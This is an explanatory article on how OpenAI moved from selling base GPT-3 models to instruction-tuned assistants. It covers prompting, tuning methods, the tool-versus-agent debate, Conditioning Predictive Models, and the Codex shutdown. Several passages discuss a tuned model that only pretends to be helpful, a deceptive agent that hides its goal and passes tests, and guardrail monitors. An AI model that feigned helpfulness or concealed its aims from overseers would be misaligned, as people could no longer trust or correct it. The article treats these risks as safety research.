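# The commercial retreat from base language models to instruction-tuned assistants, 2020–2023

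## What a base model is and what instruction tuning changes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next words in an enormous quantity of text. This stage, pretraining, is by far the most expensive, and it produces a *base model*. Developers usually then train the base model further to carry out requests instead of merely continuing them, a step called *instruction tuning*. Chatbots such as ChatGPT have gone through both stages. In 2020 the American company OpenAI began selling access to a base model, GPT-3. By the end of 2023 nearly all of its business ran on instruction-tuned models, and it was days from shutting down the original GPT-3.

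Shanahan (2022) observed in *Talking About Large Language Models* that people use the same term for the bare predictor and for the assistant that a company builds around it. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who needs a model to do useful work.

### Predicting the next token

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, or single characters, including punctuation marks. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) defines the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Shanahan's example, the model assigns most of the probability to "little" after "Twinkle twinkle".

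During pretraining, the training software compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it would have given that token a slightly higher probability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a model with 175 billion parameters trained this way on 300 billion tokens. Roughly four-fifths of the text came from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia.

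A program produces text from the model's probabilities by *sampling*. It draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the program takes the most likely token almost every time. Because the draw is random, the same opening text (the *prompt*) can lead to many different continuations, and a single output is weak evidence of what a model can do. When Brown and colleagues studied GPT-3's social biases, they drew 800 continuations of each prompt.

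Nothing in this procedure refers to a user or to what a user might want. Shanahan argued that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking the model which words are most likely to follow that string in the body of text that humans have written. The likely continuation, "Neil Armstrong", is also the right answer. The two coincide often enough to make a base model useful, but when they differ, the model produces the likely continuation.

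### A request as text to be continued

Base and instruction-tuned models differ most clearly when the prompt is an instruction. On the web, instructions often appear in lists, such as sets of exercises or exam papers, where the text most likely to follow an instruction is another instruction.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this. The paper presents InstructGPT, a family of instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. The prompt is a one-sentence instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, none of which mentioned the frog. One was about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their stories, another was about a young man's adventure in a distant age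 with a girl of that time, and the last was about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. The tuned model of the same size wrote the story. In it, a lost and exhausted frog whose only aim is to reach ancient Greece jumps into a time machine and comes out on a starry night among the sloping streets and small inns of the ancient town.

GPT-3's output is quite good as a continuation of a page of writing exercises. It keeps to the language, the genre and (mostly) the theme, and fails only if the reader wanted a story. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate this point, but they did not select among the outputs, and they gave GPT-3 only the bare sentence. Another of their examples suggests how much the result depended on wording and luck. The prompt contained a short piece of code and a question about the purpose of one list in it. GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice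 options and no answer. Over repeated runs, it answered the question about half the time, so it had the ability, but the plain question did not reliably elicit it.

Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

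### Few-shot prompts

The remedy is to give the model a document that would naturally continue with the text one wants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) calls this *conditioning*, because the prompt fixes what has already appeared and the model produces what would probably come next. The prompt can be indirect. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, which describes the methods of the pseudonymous writer Janus, reports that GPT-3 sorts a list of numbers better when the prompt looks like an online programming tutorial's demonstration of Python's sort function.

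The commonest device is the *few-shot prompt*, which shows several worked examples and leaves the last one unfinished. Brown and colleagues set out the vocabulary. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds a single example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. For the frog story a couple of examples might do. In English translation, such a prompt could run:

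```
VERY SHORT STORIES FOR CHILDREN

Subject: a hedgehog who learns to swim
Story: Every morning Hugo sat on the bank and watched the ducks. One day he tied two corks to his belly and stepped in. By evening he had lost the corks and not noticed.

Subject: a cat who opens a bakery
Story: Minette baked at night, when the street was quiet. The mice came first, for the crumbs. She let them stay, and put them in charge of the cheese rolls.

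Subject: a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece
Story:
```

The prompt contains no request. It has a heading, two finished stories, and a subject for a third, and it ends with "Story:". The most likely continuation is a third story on that subject. If the examples are in French, the continuation will probably be in French too.

Brown and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of framing on LAMBADA, a standard test of whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a base model assigns some probability to words that would continue the sentence. The researchers therefore rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank items, each with its answer after an arrow, and put several solved items before the one to be completed. With these examples, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% with none. With only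 one example, its accuracy fell to 72.5%, perhaps because a single example does not establish a pattern.

The user of a base model must first imagine what sort of document would contain the text they need. Ouyang and colleagues list invented but realistic examples of the prompts customers sent to each model. To get a simple summary from GPT-3, the customer writes that a second-grader asked what a passage means, pastes in the passage, and then begins a sentence about having rephrased it in plain terms. To get the same from the instruction-tuned model, the customer writes "Summarize this for a second-grade student". Customers so rarely sent GPT-3 bare instructions that OpenAI had to hire people to write some before it could train its first tuned model.

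The user also has to supply the examples, which takes little effort when the task is to mark tweets as positive or negative, but much more when each example is a long report or story. With GPT-3, the examples, the new material and the output together had to fit within 2,048 tokens. Examples can also influence more than the format of the output. *The Grounding Gap*, a 2026 comparison of how people and language models describe abstract concepts, used three examples per prompt because more than half the outputs of recent small base models were unusable with only one. It reports that slanting the two added examples towards one type of answer shifted the base models' answers that way by 6 to 8 percentage points, about double the shift in tuned models.

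A base model also tends to keep writing after the requested passage is complete, so the customer's own software has to cut the text off in the right place. After the frog story, the most likely next line is "Subject:" followed by a fourth animal. In one sample in the InstructGPT paper, the prompt is a silly question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 continued with a new question about socks, answered it, then added another question and answered that too. Finding a prompt that works also takes trial and error. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for opening text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used the best result in their comparisons.

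A developer can do much of this prompting once, out of sight, so the public need not have had to do it. Shanahan describes a question-answering service built on a bare model, in which the software places a hidden script before the user's question. The script introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, then gives a few sample questions and answers. The model fills in the agent's next line. A prompted base model can also outperform its tuned version. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that, with eight worked examples, most medium-sized and large base models beat their tuned versions at grade-school mathematics on a measure that allows each model twenty attempts per problem.

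### How tuning works

Instruction tuning usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT. People write good answers to a collection of requests, and the developer trains the base model on the pairs. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a small, uniform set of documents in which an answer always follows a request, instead of billions of tokens of assorted web pages. After this training, the most likely continuation of "write a story about a frog" is a story about a frog. One could think of SFT as moving the few-shot examples from the prompt into the model, so that they take up no space in the prompt and the user never has to write them.

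The second method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), uses people's judgements of the model's own answers. The model generates several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developer uses many such rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model then answers a new batch of requests, the reward model scores each answer, and the training software changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the first model from drifting too far from where it started. RLHF thus trains the model to produce whatever scores well, whereas SFT trains it to match text that somebody wrote. The model also picks up the habits of the people who judge its answers, along with their standards. InstructGPT answered a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin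 with a long paragraph on why nobody could say for certain, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected the cause was their own instruction to reward humility about facts.

Both methods use far less compute and data than pretraining. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI reported that tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining. It inferred that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. This evidence is only suggestive, since a little training might still teach something new, but it fits with GPT-3 answering the code question half the time. If OpenAI was right, customers who paid for a tuned model were mostly getting easier and more reliable access to the same abilities.

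### "Text in, text out"

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A customer's software sent a prompt over the internet to the model on OpenAI's machines and received text back, so the customer never held a copy of the model. When OpenAI (2020) announced the service, it stressed that most AI products did one job, while this one had a "text in, text out" interface that people could try on virtually any task in English. The API would respond to a prompt with a completion, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". Customers could "program" it with a few examples, though the company warned that success would vary with the complexity of the task. This was a fair description, written for buyers, of a base model and few-shot prompting. The announcement also mentioned in passing that customers could improve results by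 training on their own data or on feedback from people.

Some AI safety researchers cared how a product like this would do because a system trained to pursue goals may pursue the wrong ones, and a system that only predicts might avoid some of that danger. Its safety would be of limited use if everyone preferred goal-directed systems, so Hubinger and colleagues asked whether there is anything one could do with a predictive model that is "both safe and competitive". The GPT-3 API was the first large commercial trial of selling a predictor. OpenAI did not set it up to settle that question, but it could show whether people with work to do and a choice of models would keep paying for one that only continued their text. OpenAI's own researchers already had doubts. In the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues wrote that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought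 of as taking goal-directed actions".

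## The argument that pure predictors could compete

Years before companies sold access to language models, people argued about whether passive AI systems could compete with active ones. The Singularity Institute, a small charity devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, expected such AI to be an *agent*, a system that acts in the world to achieve goals. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute's work and objected that its staff had neglected passive systems, the kind of software people already used.

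### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Practically all software already worked as a tool, so Karnofsky thought people should picture general AI that way by default, and he expected such a tool to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

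Some people had told him that developers racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the right response was security measures to stop them. He may be right, but his answer doesn't address whether people who stuck to tools would fall behind.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agent AIs would outcompete tool AIs. The economic argument is that a person who has to approve each action slows the system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. As the software gets better, the gain from removing the person grows. Branwen's strongest example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. Grandmasters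 at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Branwen also answered Karnofsky's example of Google Maps by arguing that drivers really want to arrive without having to drive.

In the other half of the essay, which is about intelligence, Branwen expected agents to become better even at answering questions, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up. The Go-playing program AlphaGo reached professional level by first learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also gave a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer.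 This is true of the best possible systems with enough data, but it doesn't follow that agents are cheaper or quicker to build. Branwen granted that they are harder to implement and can need far more computing power to train, and that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow their adoption.

InstructGPT and the first version of ChatGPT were still tools by Karnofsky's definition, because they gave text to a person who decided what to do with it. His definition depends on who carries out the action, and that did not change when developers trained base models further to make chat assistants. The shift to assistants is therefore weak evidence for or against Branwen's economic argument. It is more relevant to the argument about intelligence, which is partly about training methods.

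### What tuning does to a predictor

Real predictive models existed by January 2023, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Conditioning Predictive Models*. The paper's section on competitiveness addresses two questions. The first, *implementation competitiveness*, is how hard the model is to build compared with the alternatives, for instance in computing power or data. The second, *performance competitiveness*, is whether the finished model could perform comparably to other AI systems.

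*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date. Cost covers both building and running a system, and date means how soon a developer can build it. Running costs matter a good deal for base models. A company that sells a tuned model has already built the base model and can offer it without further training, but customers may have to spend hours on prompts before they get anything useful from the base model.

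Hubinger and colleagues argued that pure predictors could compete on implementation because the most capable models of the time already seemed to be well described as predictors. Pretraining took the vast majority of the computing power, and they guessed, as OpenAI did, that tuning mostly targets abilities the model already has. If so, a predictor would have nearly everything that makes a modern language model capable. They warned, however, that "all bets are off" if some other method displaced pretraining followed by tuning.

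They then considered two possible effects of tuning a predictor. Tuning might pick out a *conditional* of the pretrained model, so that the tuned model behaves as the base model would if given some particular extra context. An assistant would then be predicting what comes next in documents where somebody helpful is answering questions. Alternatively, tuning might turn the model into something other than a predictor, such as an agent that tries to get high scores.

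If tuning selects a conditional, the paper's approach is a more careful version of what the leading companies already do, and it should be competitive by default. Developers would have to avoid prompts and training that lead the model to predict the output of other AI systems, which might be dangerous, but Hubinger and colleagues hoped this burden would be modest. "Predict a human researcher" may even be a simpler condition to impose than the usual aim of a helpful, harmless and honest agent. If tuning instead destroys the predictor, cautious developers would have to stop tuning or change it substantially, while their rivals carried on with models to which none of the paper's safety methods would apply.

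The answer may depend on the training method. They thought most supervised fine-tuning was "basically fine" because it essentially continues pretraining, but they considered training on the model's own highly rated outputs much the same as reinforcement learning.

They were less sure about RLHF. It is attractive because it can impose conditions that are hard to write as a prompt. A reward can stand for "some text that meets these criteria", while a prompt has to be one particular text. But one reward can fit several conditions. A model that scores well for helpfulness could be predicting a helpful AI, or an AI that pretends to be helpful. RLHF might also stop the model from predicting at all. To predict a very helpful person, a model needs to work out how that person would reach a goal. Since RLHF rewards only this narrow prediction, training could keep the model's goal-seeking part and discard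 the rest of its representation of the person.

The hopeful possibility, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, is that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned in a particular way. The paper describes this as "plausible, but uncertain", and cites as somewhat encouraging a mathematical result that treats RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the base model as a way of updating that model on evidence.

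*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning differently. According to the paper, a language model trained on human text is not goal-directed, but developers typically make it so through instruction tuning and RLHF. The claim is part of the paper's definition of agency and is no better tested than the hypothesis it contradicts. If the claim is right, the companies that moved from base models to assistants gave up the property that made predictors attractive.

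### People, agents and chains of reasoning

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that language models would probably be the first powerful AI systems. On that assumption, careful conditioning only has to match what other people can do with a language model. It is still at a disadvantage, because it lets the model predict people (including people with better tools or more time) but never other AIs.

This rules out tasks that no conceivable group of people could perform. They called the ceiling "max human" and defined it as whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. That is far above the level needed for the summaries and stories that customers wanted from GPT-3. It is also above what a model would reach by copying particular people, since a predictor can in principle continue the work of a researcher who has never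 existed. They conceded that agents would outperform predictors on tasks above the ceiling. They hoped that the first models powerful enough to transform society would fall below it, and that people could use those models to help make the next ones safe.

Even below the ceiling, predicting people causes a problem for anyone selling an assistant. A model that is predicting a helpful person will say yes when asked whether it is human. This could confuse users, and the proposed EU AI Act included a ban on AI that impersonates people without disclosing it. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it would be "an important gap" if nobody could build safe assistants by predicting humans. They suggested predicting a person who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the first one's answers so that they no longer claim to come from a human. They admitted that such odd conditions might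 cause the model to predict an AI instead.

The most basic reason to expect agents to do better than predictors is that agents can plan over long periods. The paper answers that a model can predict people who plan. A harder version of the objection is that a person's plan doesn't account for how the model should divide its own attention and computing time, which an agent might manage better. The paper replies that any competent predictor must also decide what to concentrate on. Prediction could also waste effort, because pretraining rewards a model for guessing synonyms, formatting and other details that hardly matter to the person who wants a task done. According to the paper, this waste should shrink as models improve, since the details are easier to learn than the substance. A prompt that fixes the style and layout would also remove some of it.

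Hubinger and colleagues had more trouble with *chain-of-thought* prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The steps make it more likely that the model is predicting a good reasoner, and they break one hard prediction into several easier ones. They thought that any competitive use of a predictor was very likely to need something of this kind. But people divide problems into steps that suit human abilities. A model that recalls obscure facts instantly but often makes mistakes in long calculations would do best with steps that rely on recall, and it won't necessarily find them by predicting how a mathematician would proceed.

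One remedy would be to predict people whose strengths resemble the model's, and another would be to predict a person who breaks up the problem for an AI to solve. Either could bring back the danger that the rule against predicting AIs was meant to remove. The first raises the model's estimate of the chance that the supposed person is really an AI, and the second makes it more likely that the predicted world contains powerful AIs. The paper called this "overall a serious problem" but remained optimistic that human-style reasoning would be enough below the ceiling. The obvious alternative is to reward a model for reasoning in whatever way works best for it, which developers have since done on a large scale.

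### Two readings and six premises

The claim that predictors can compete has two readings. The *strong reading* is that an untuned base model with suitable prompts can compete with tuned models as a product. The *weak reading* is that a competitive model can be tuned and still essentially be a predictor.

Hubinger and colleagues, writing about a year after OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, defended something closer to the weak reading. They used "conditioning" for any method that produces a conditional of the pretrained model, explicitly including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a penalty. They were also thinking mainly of future models. A developer might want to condition on an article having really appeared on a newspaper's website, which takes more than typing the newspaper's name at the top. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that this was difficult with the models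 of the day but assumed that later ones would allow it.

Their own experience counted against the strong reading. When they prompted models to write a full solution to the problem of AI alignment, they found it harder to get a real attempt from davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, than from the InstructGPT models. Presenting the text as a technical report from a research organisation did not seem to work on davinci. They tried only one unusual task, and informally, but they had good reason to want a base model to do well.

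The table breaks the argument into six premises, worded more definitely than in the paper so that evidence can count for or against each one.

| Premise | What experiments should find if it is true | What the market should look like if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Pretraining supplies most of a model's ability, and tuning mostly directs it. (Both readings) | With good prompts or repeated attempts, base models solve nearly everything their tuned versions solve. | Tuning is cheap, so any company with a strong base model can soon sell a strong assistant. |
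| **2.** Prompts direct that ability about as well as tuning does, at a cost users accept. (Strong reading) | Judges like a well-prompted base model's answers about as much as those of a tuned model of the same size. | Skilled customers keep buying base models, especially developers who can write one prompt and hide it inside a product. |
| **3.** A tuned model can be competitive and remain a predictor. (Weak reading) | A competitive tuned model behaves as its base model would with extra context, and its apparent aims change when the context changes. | Nothing in particular, because customers pay for the output whatever produces it. |
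| **4.** The work people want done is within reach of some group of people. (Both readings) | Restricting a model to predictions of people costs little on the tasks customers bring. | The restriction puts off few customers until models overtake the best human teams. |
| **5.** Within that range, predicting people who plan works as well as an agent. (Both readings) | A predictor completes long tasks about as often as a model trained to complete them. | Models trained to act do not displace predictors that run inside similar software. |
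| **6.** Reasoning as a person would is nearly as effective as reasoning adapted to the model. (Both readings) | Rewarding a model for successful reasoning gains little over a good chain-of-thought prompt. | Customers will not pay much more for models with that training. |

Hubinger and colleagues did not argue for premise 2, and their argument can hold without it. Premises 4 to 6 concern competition with agents and matter more for future systems than for GPT-3. For 2020 to 2023, the strong reading depends mostly on premises 1 and 2, while the weak reading depends on premises 1 and 3. Sales figures could provide substantial evidence against the strong reading but almost none against the weak one.

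The weak reading may seem defective because almost any tuned model can be described as a base model plus some imagined context, so no result would count against the claim. The paper does give the hypothesis some content. If a developer changes the context, a predictor should start to predict somebody else, whereas an agent would keep pursuing its goal and might hide that it was doing so. This difference is hard to observe, however, because a deceptive agent would look like a predictor in most tests.

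### Predictors inside agents

Rubi Hudson, one of the paper's co-authors, restated the case in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024). By then the idea had largely failed to catch on, and most of the co-authors had turned to other work. Hudson still thought predictors would be competitive, because "for the moment at least" they were the cutting edge.

Hudson's restatement adds an argument about timing. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences must be able to predict those consequences, so it contains a predictor that developers could extract. A predictor also becomes an agent once somebody adds software that proposes actions and evaluates the predicted outcomes. By default, superhuman predictors and superhuman agents therefore arrive at the same time, which makes the predictor "date-competitive" in Kokotajlo's terms.

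The same argument weakens the commercial case. A laboratory with the best predictor can turn it into the best agent with a little extra work, and Hudson thought the largest risk was perhaps that nobody would use the predictor as a predictor. The only proposed remedy was to persuade the leading laboratories to choose the predictor. This concedes a good deal to Branwen, because even if a predictor were cheap, capable and available on time, its owner might still earn more by converting it into an agent.

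A commenter on Hudson's post doubted that the method would compete even with ordinary tuning. Its safety depends on knowing what condition a prompt imposes. If developers try prompts until the output improves, they are doing by hand roughly what reinforcement learning does, and they understand the result no better. If they use only conditions they understand, they will probably get less out of the model. The commenter imagined that a well-tuned GPT-6 might be as useful as a GPT-8 controlled only by conditioning. Waiting for GPT-8 would require laboratories to coordinate, and the larger model would be more dangerous. Hudson mostly agreed about current models, but expected the bigger ones to arrive anyway and RLHF to become riskier with them, which is a reason to study predictors but doesn't show that they would compete.

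Bengio's group proposes a different kind of predictor, called *Scientist AI*. In the 2025 design, one component generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true. Bengio and colleagues wrote that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems and that only global coordination can end the race, and they did not predict that Scientist AI would win an open contest. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system can supply many of the same benefits. In science, for example, Scientist AI would propose the most informative experiments and people could carry them out. This might work well where experiments are already slow, but it keeps the human step that Branwen identified as the bottleneck.

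The design also loses some of the advantage in implementation. In the short term, the group planned to fine-tune an existing model as a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm an agent's proposed action could do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The long-term version requires training from scratch with a new objective, so its developers could not start from the pretrained models that companies already have. They also could not save money by using a small model, because Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

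In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which considered the objection that rivals would outcompete any system that did not run experiments, ask questions and use tools. They replied that the whole system can do these things while the predictor inside it only estimates probabilities. The agency would come from the surrounding code, which people can inspect. They left the design of such an agent to later work.

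The 2026 paper proves a safety result under stated assumptions but has no comparable result about usefulness. Bengio and colleagues wrote that competitive predictive performance depends on separate premises, which they support with informal arguments. Their claims about accuracy apply in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. They describe the software that would turn raw text into records of who claimed what only as a list of requirements. The predictor is still theoretical, so customers cannot yet compare it with a commercial model.

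*AI Safety* (2026) describes the predictor as a supervisor for agents. For example, an agent might propose to install a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the consequences. A predictor in this role doesn't have to outsell agents, but it has to be accurate and cheap enough that companies running agents will pay for it, even though its forecasts will sometimes be a reason to stop.

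## What was offered and what was withdrawn

If well-prompted base models can compete with tuned ones, skilled customers should keep buying them, but they can do so only while somebody sells a base model of comparable quality. OpenAI's documents show that this period was shorter than the dates of the retreat suggest, because the company withdrew its base models through four separate decisions.

In January 2022 OpenAI made a tuned model the default for customers who didn't name a model. After March 2022 it stopped offering the public its newest base models. In August 2023 it released smaller replacements for the old base models. It scheduled access to those replacements to end in September 2026. Customers who switched to a tuned model after January 2022 could still have requested the base model by name, but most of those who switched in January 2024 had no such choice.

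| Date | What OpenAI did | Base models customers could use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2020 | Opened its API in a private beta | GPT-3, for approved customers |
| January 2021 | Began testing instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Opened Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on code, as a free limited beta | GPT-3 and Codex |
| 27 January 2022 | Made the tuned models the default | GPT-3 and Codex, by name |
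| 15 March 2022 | Presented text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002 | GPT-3 and a stronger base model, code-davinci-002 |
| 28 November 2022 | Released text-davinci-003 | No change |
| 30 November 2022 | Released ChatGPT | No change |
| March 2023 | Introduced the chat interface, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | No change, and no public base version of GPT-4 |
| 20–23 March 2023 | Withdrew Codex, then kept it for approved researchers | GPT-3 |
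| 6 July 2023 | Gave six months' notice of the end of the original GPT-3 models | GPT-3 |
| 22 August 2023 | Released babbage-002 and davinci-002 | GPT-3 and the two replacements |
| 4 January 2024 | Retired the original GPT-3 models and code-davinci-002 | babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 28 October 2024 | Stopped new fine-tuning on the two replacements | babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 28 September 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of both | None |

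Most of the dates from 2023 onwards come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of retired models. The company has edited the list over the years. For example, it now recommends gpt-4o as the replacement for Codex models it shut down more than a year before gpt-4o came out, so the list is more reliable for dates than for the advice customers received at the time.

### From private beta to a new default

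At first, OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API only to customers it had approved, and the service was free for two months, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. Reddit, the legal research firm Casetext and the chatbot company Replika were among those that tried it before the launch. OpenAI also reviewed each app before it could go live, and considered apps that let people generate large amounts of any text they liked especially easy to misuse. Later that year it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. OpenAI had by then received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API, and it told existing users that the deal would not affect their access.

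The first tuned models reached customers in January 2021, seven months after the launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* describes this as a pilot with select customers. OpenAI collected the requests these customers typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and trained the later InstructGPT models on some of them after its staff had removed personal details.

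On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made the tuned models the default, as Axios reported the same day. OpenAI had trained them on the same human feedback as the models in the InstructGPT paper but with a slightly different method, so the paper's experiments tested models similar but not identical to the commercial ones.

OpenAI kept selling its base models, at the same prices as tuned models of the same size. When it retired them, it recorded a price of $20 per million tokens for both davinci, the largest base model, and the tuned text-davinci-001. Prices also matched at the smaller sizes, down to $0.40 for both ada and text-ada-001.

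### Which models were base models

OpenAI's model names are a poor guide to which models were tuned. Ada, babbage, curie and davinci were the original GPT-3 base models. Models with names beginning with "text-" were tuned, apart from a few other products. Names beginning with "code-" belonged mostly to Codex, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on computer code. Codex counts as a base model because this extra training was still only next-token prediction, not instruction tuning.

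The confusing case is code-davinci-002. In March 2022 OpenAI presented it as the latest version of Codex, and text-davinci-002 as the latest version of GPT-3. Both came with a new feature that filled a gap in a text based on the words on either side. *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, a forum post by an early user, dates the release to 15 March. Nothing in the announcement suggested that one model was derived from the other.

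According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), code-davinci-002 was the base of a new series, GPT-3.5, and OpenAI tuned it to make text-davinci-002. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) reports the same lineage, citing an index of models that OpenAI had published for researchers. OpenAI's list of retired models likewise puts code-davinci-002 under "Base GPT models". For a year, then, the strongest base model OpenAI offered the public was a free product for programmers.

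| Model | Made from | Further training | Base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage, curie, davinci | Pretraining | None | Yes |
| davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-001 | davinci | Instruction tuning | No |
| code-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | More prediction, on code | Yes |
| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining on text and code | None to follow instructions | Yes |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Human-written answers and the model's own best-rated answers | No |
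| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimised for chat | No |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | A GPT-3.5 model | Similar to text-davinci-003 | No |
| babbage-002, davinci-002 | Pretraining | None to follow instructions | Yes |

The training of the two later "text-" models matters for the weak reading, the claim that a tuned model can still be a predictor. Scale, which supplied OpenAI with human ratings, describes text-davinci-002 in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* as the product of supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on the model's own highly scored samples. Hubinger and colleagues classed training on a model's own highly rated outputs with reinforcement learning. By their standard, OpenAI's tuned models had therefore begun to move away from plain imitation of human text before text-davinci-003, the first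 in the GPT-3.5 line with full RLHF.

Jan Leike described text-davinci-003 as a model that people rated higher "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* (2022). He added that the tuning had again needed very little computing power and data. His account fits the premise that tuning mostly directs abilities the model already has, but he led the work and gave no measurements with the remark.

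Scale's article and others shorten text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002". In August 2023 OpenAI named a base model davinci-002, so the same label can mean a tuned model in a 2022 paper and an untuned one in a 2024 paper.

For less than two months, from late January to mid-March 2022, anyone with an account could choose between davinci and a tuned version of it at the same price. After that, the best tuned models came from a stronger base, which was available untuned only as a free beta with tight usage limits. In March 2023, OpenAI introduced gpt-3.5-turbo at a tenth of the price of text-davinci-003 (Willison, 2023). Davinci still cost as much as text-davinci-003, so customers who stayed with it paid ten times the price of gpt-3.5-turbo for an older model.

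### The Codex shutdown

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed Codex users that it would end the service that Thursday. The email survives in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The shutdown covered all four Codex models, including code-davinci-002. OpenAI reminded customers that Codex had been a free limited beta since 2021 and asked everyone to move to gpt-3.5-turbo, which could write code and was more flexible with ordinary language. It conceded that the change might be "temporarily inconvenient".

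Developers in the thread explained why they couldn't simply switch. One had prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which fitted within Codex's limit of about 8,000 but not gpt-3.5-turbo's limit of 4,096. Another doubted that a chat format would suit code completion, because it lacked the feature for inserting code into the middle of a file. A third had spent time learning what worked with Codex, and had tried text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo in the same product without success. This developer thought gpt-3.5-turbo had been tuned too closely to one purpose. A fourth still had Codex running in a product and asked for more time.

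Others were content to move. One forum member preferred the chat format because it helped prevent prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is given to work on. This person also no longer had to tell the software where to cut off the output, which had been a nuisance with base models.

Researchers had a different complaint. jkronand (2023), who was writing a tutorial on prompting models to solve mathematics problems, pointed out that the papers in that field over the previous year had used code-davinci-002. Comparing two prompting methods requires keeping the model fixed, so even a better model could not replace it. In the replies, another user called code-davinci-002 the best GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 model for many tasks, in both ordinary language and code. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, also noted that people had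 been using it for many purposes besides programming, and thought the short notice was a strategic mistake when rivals were gaining ground.

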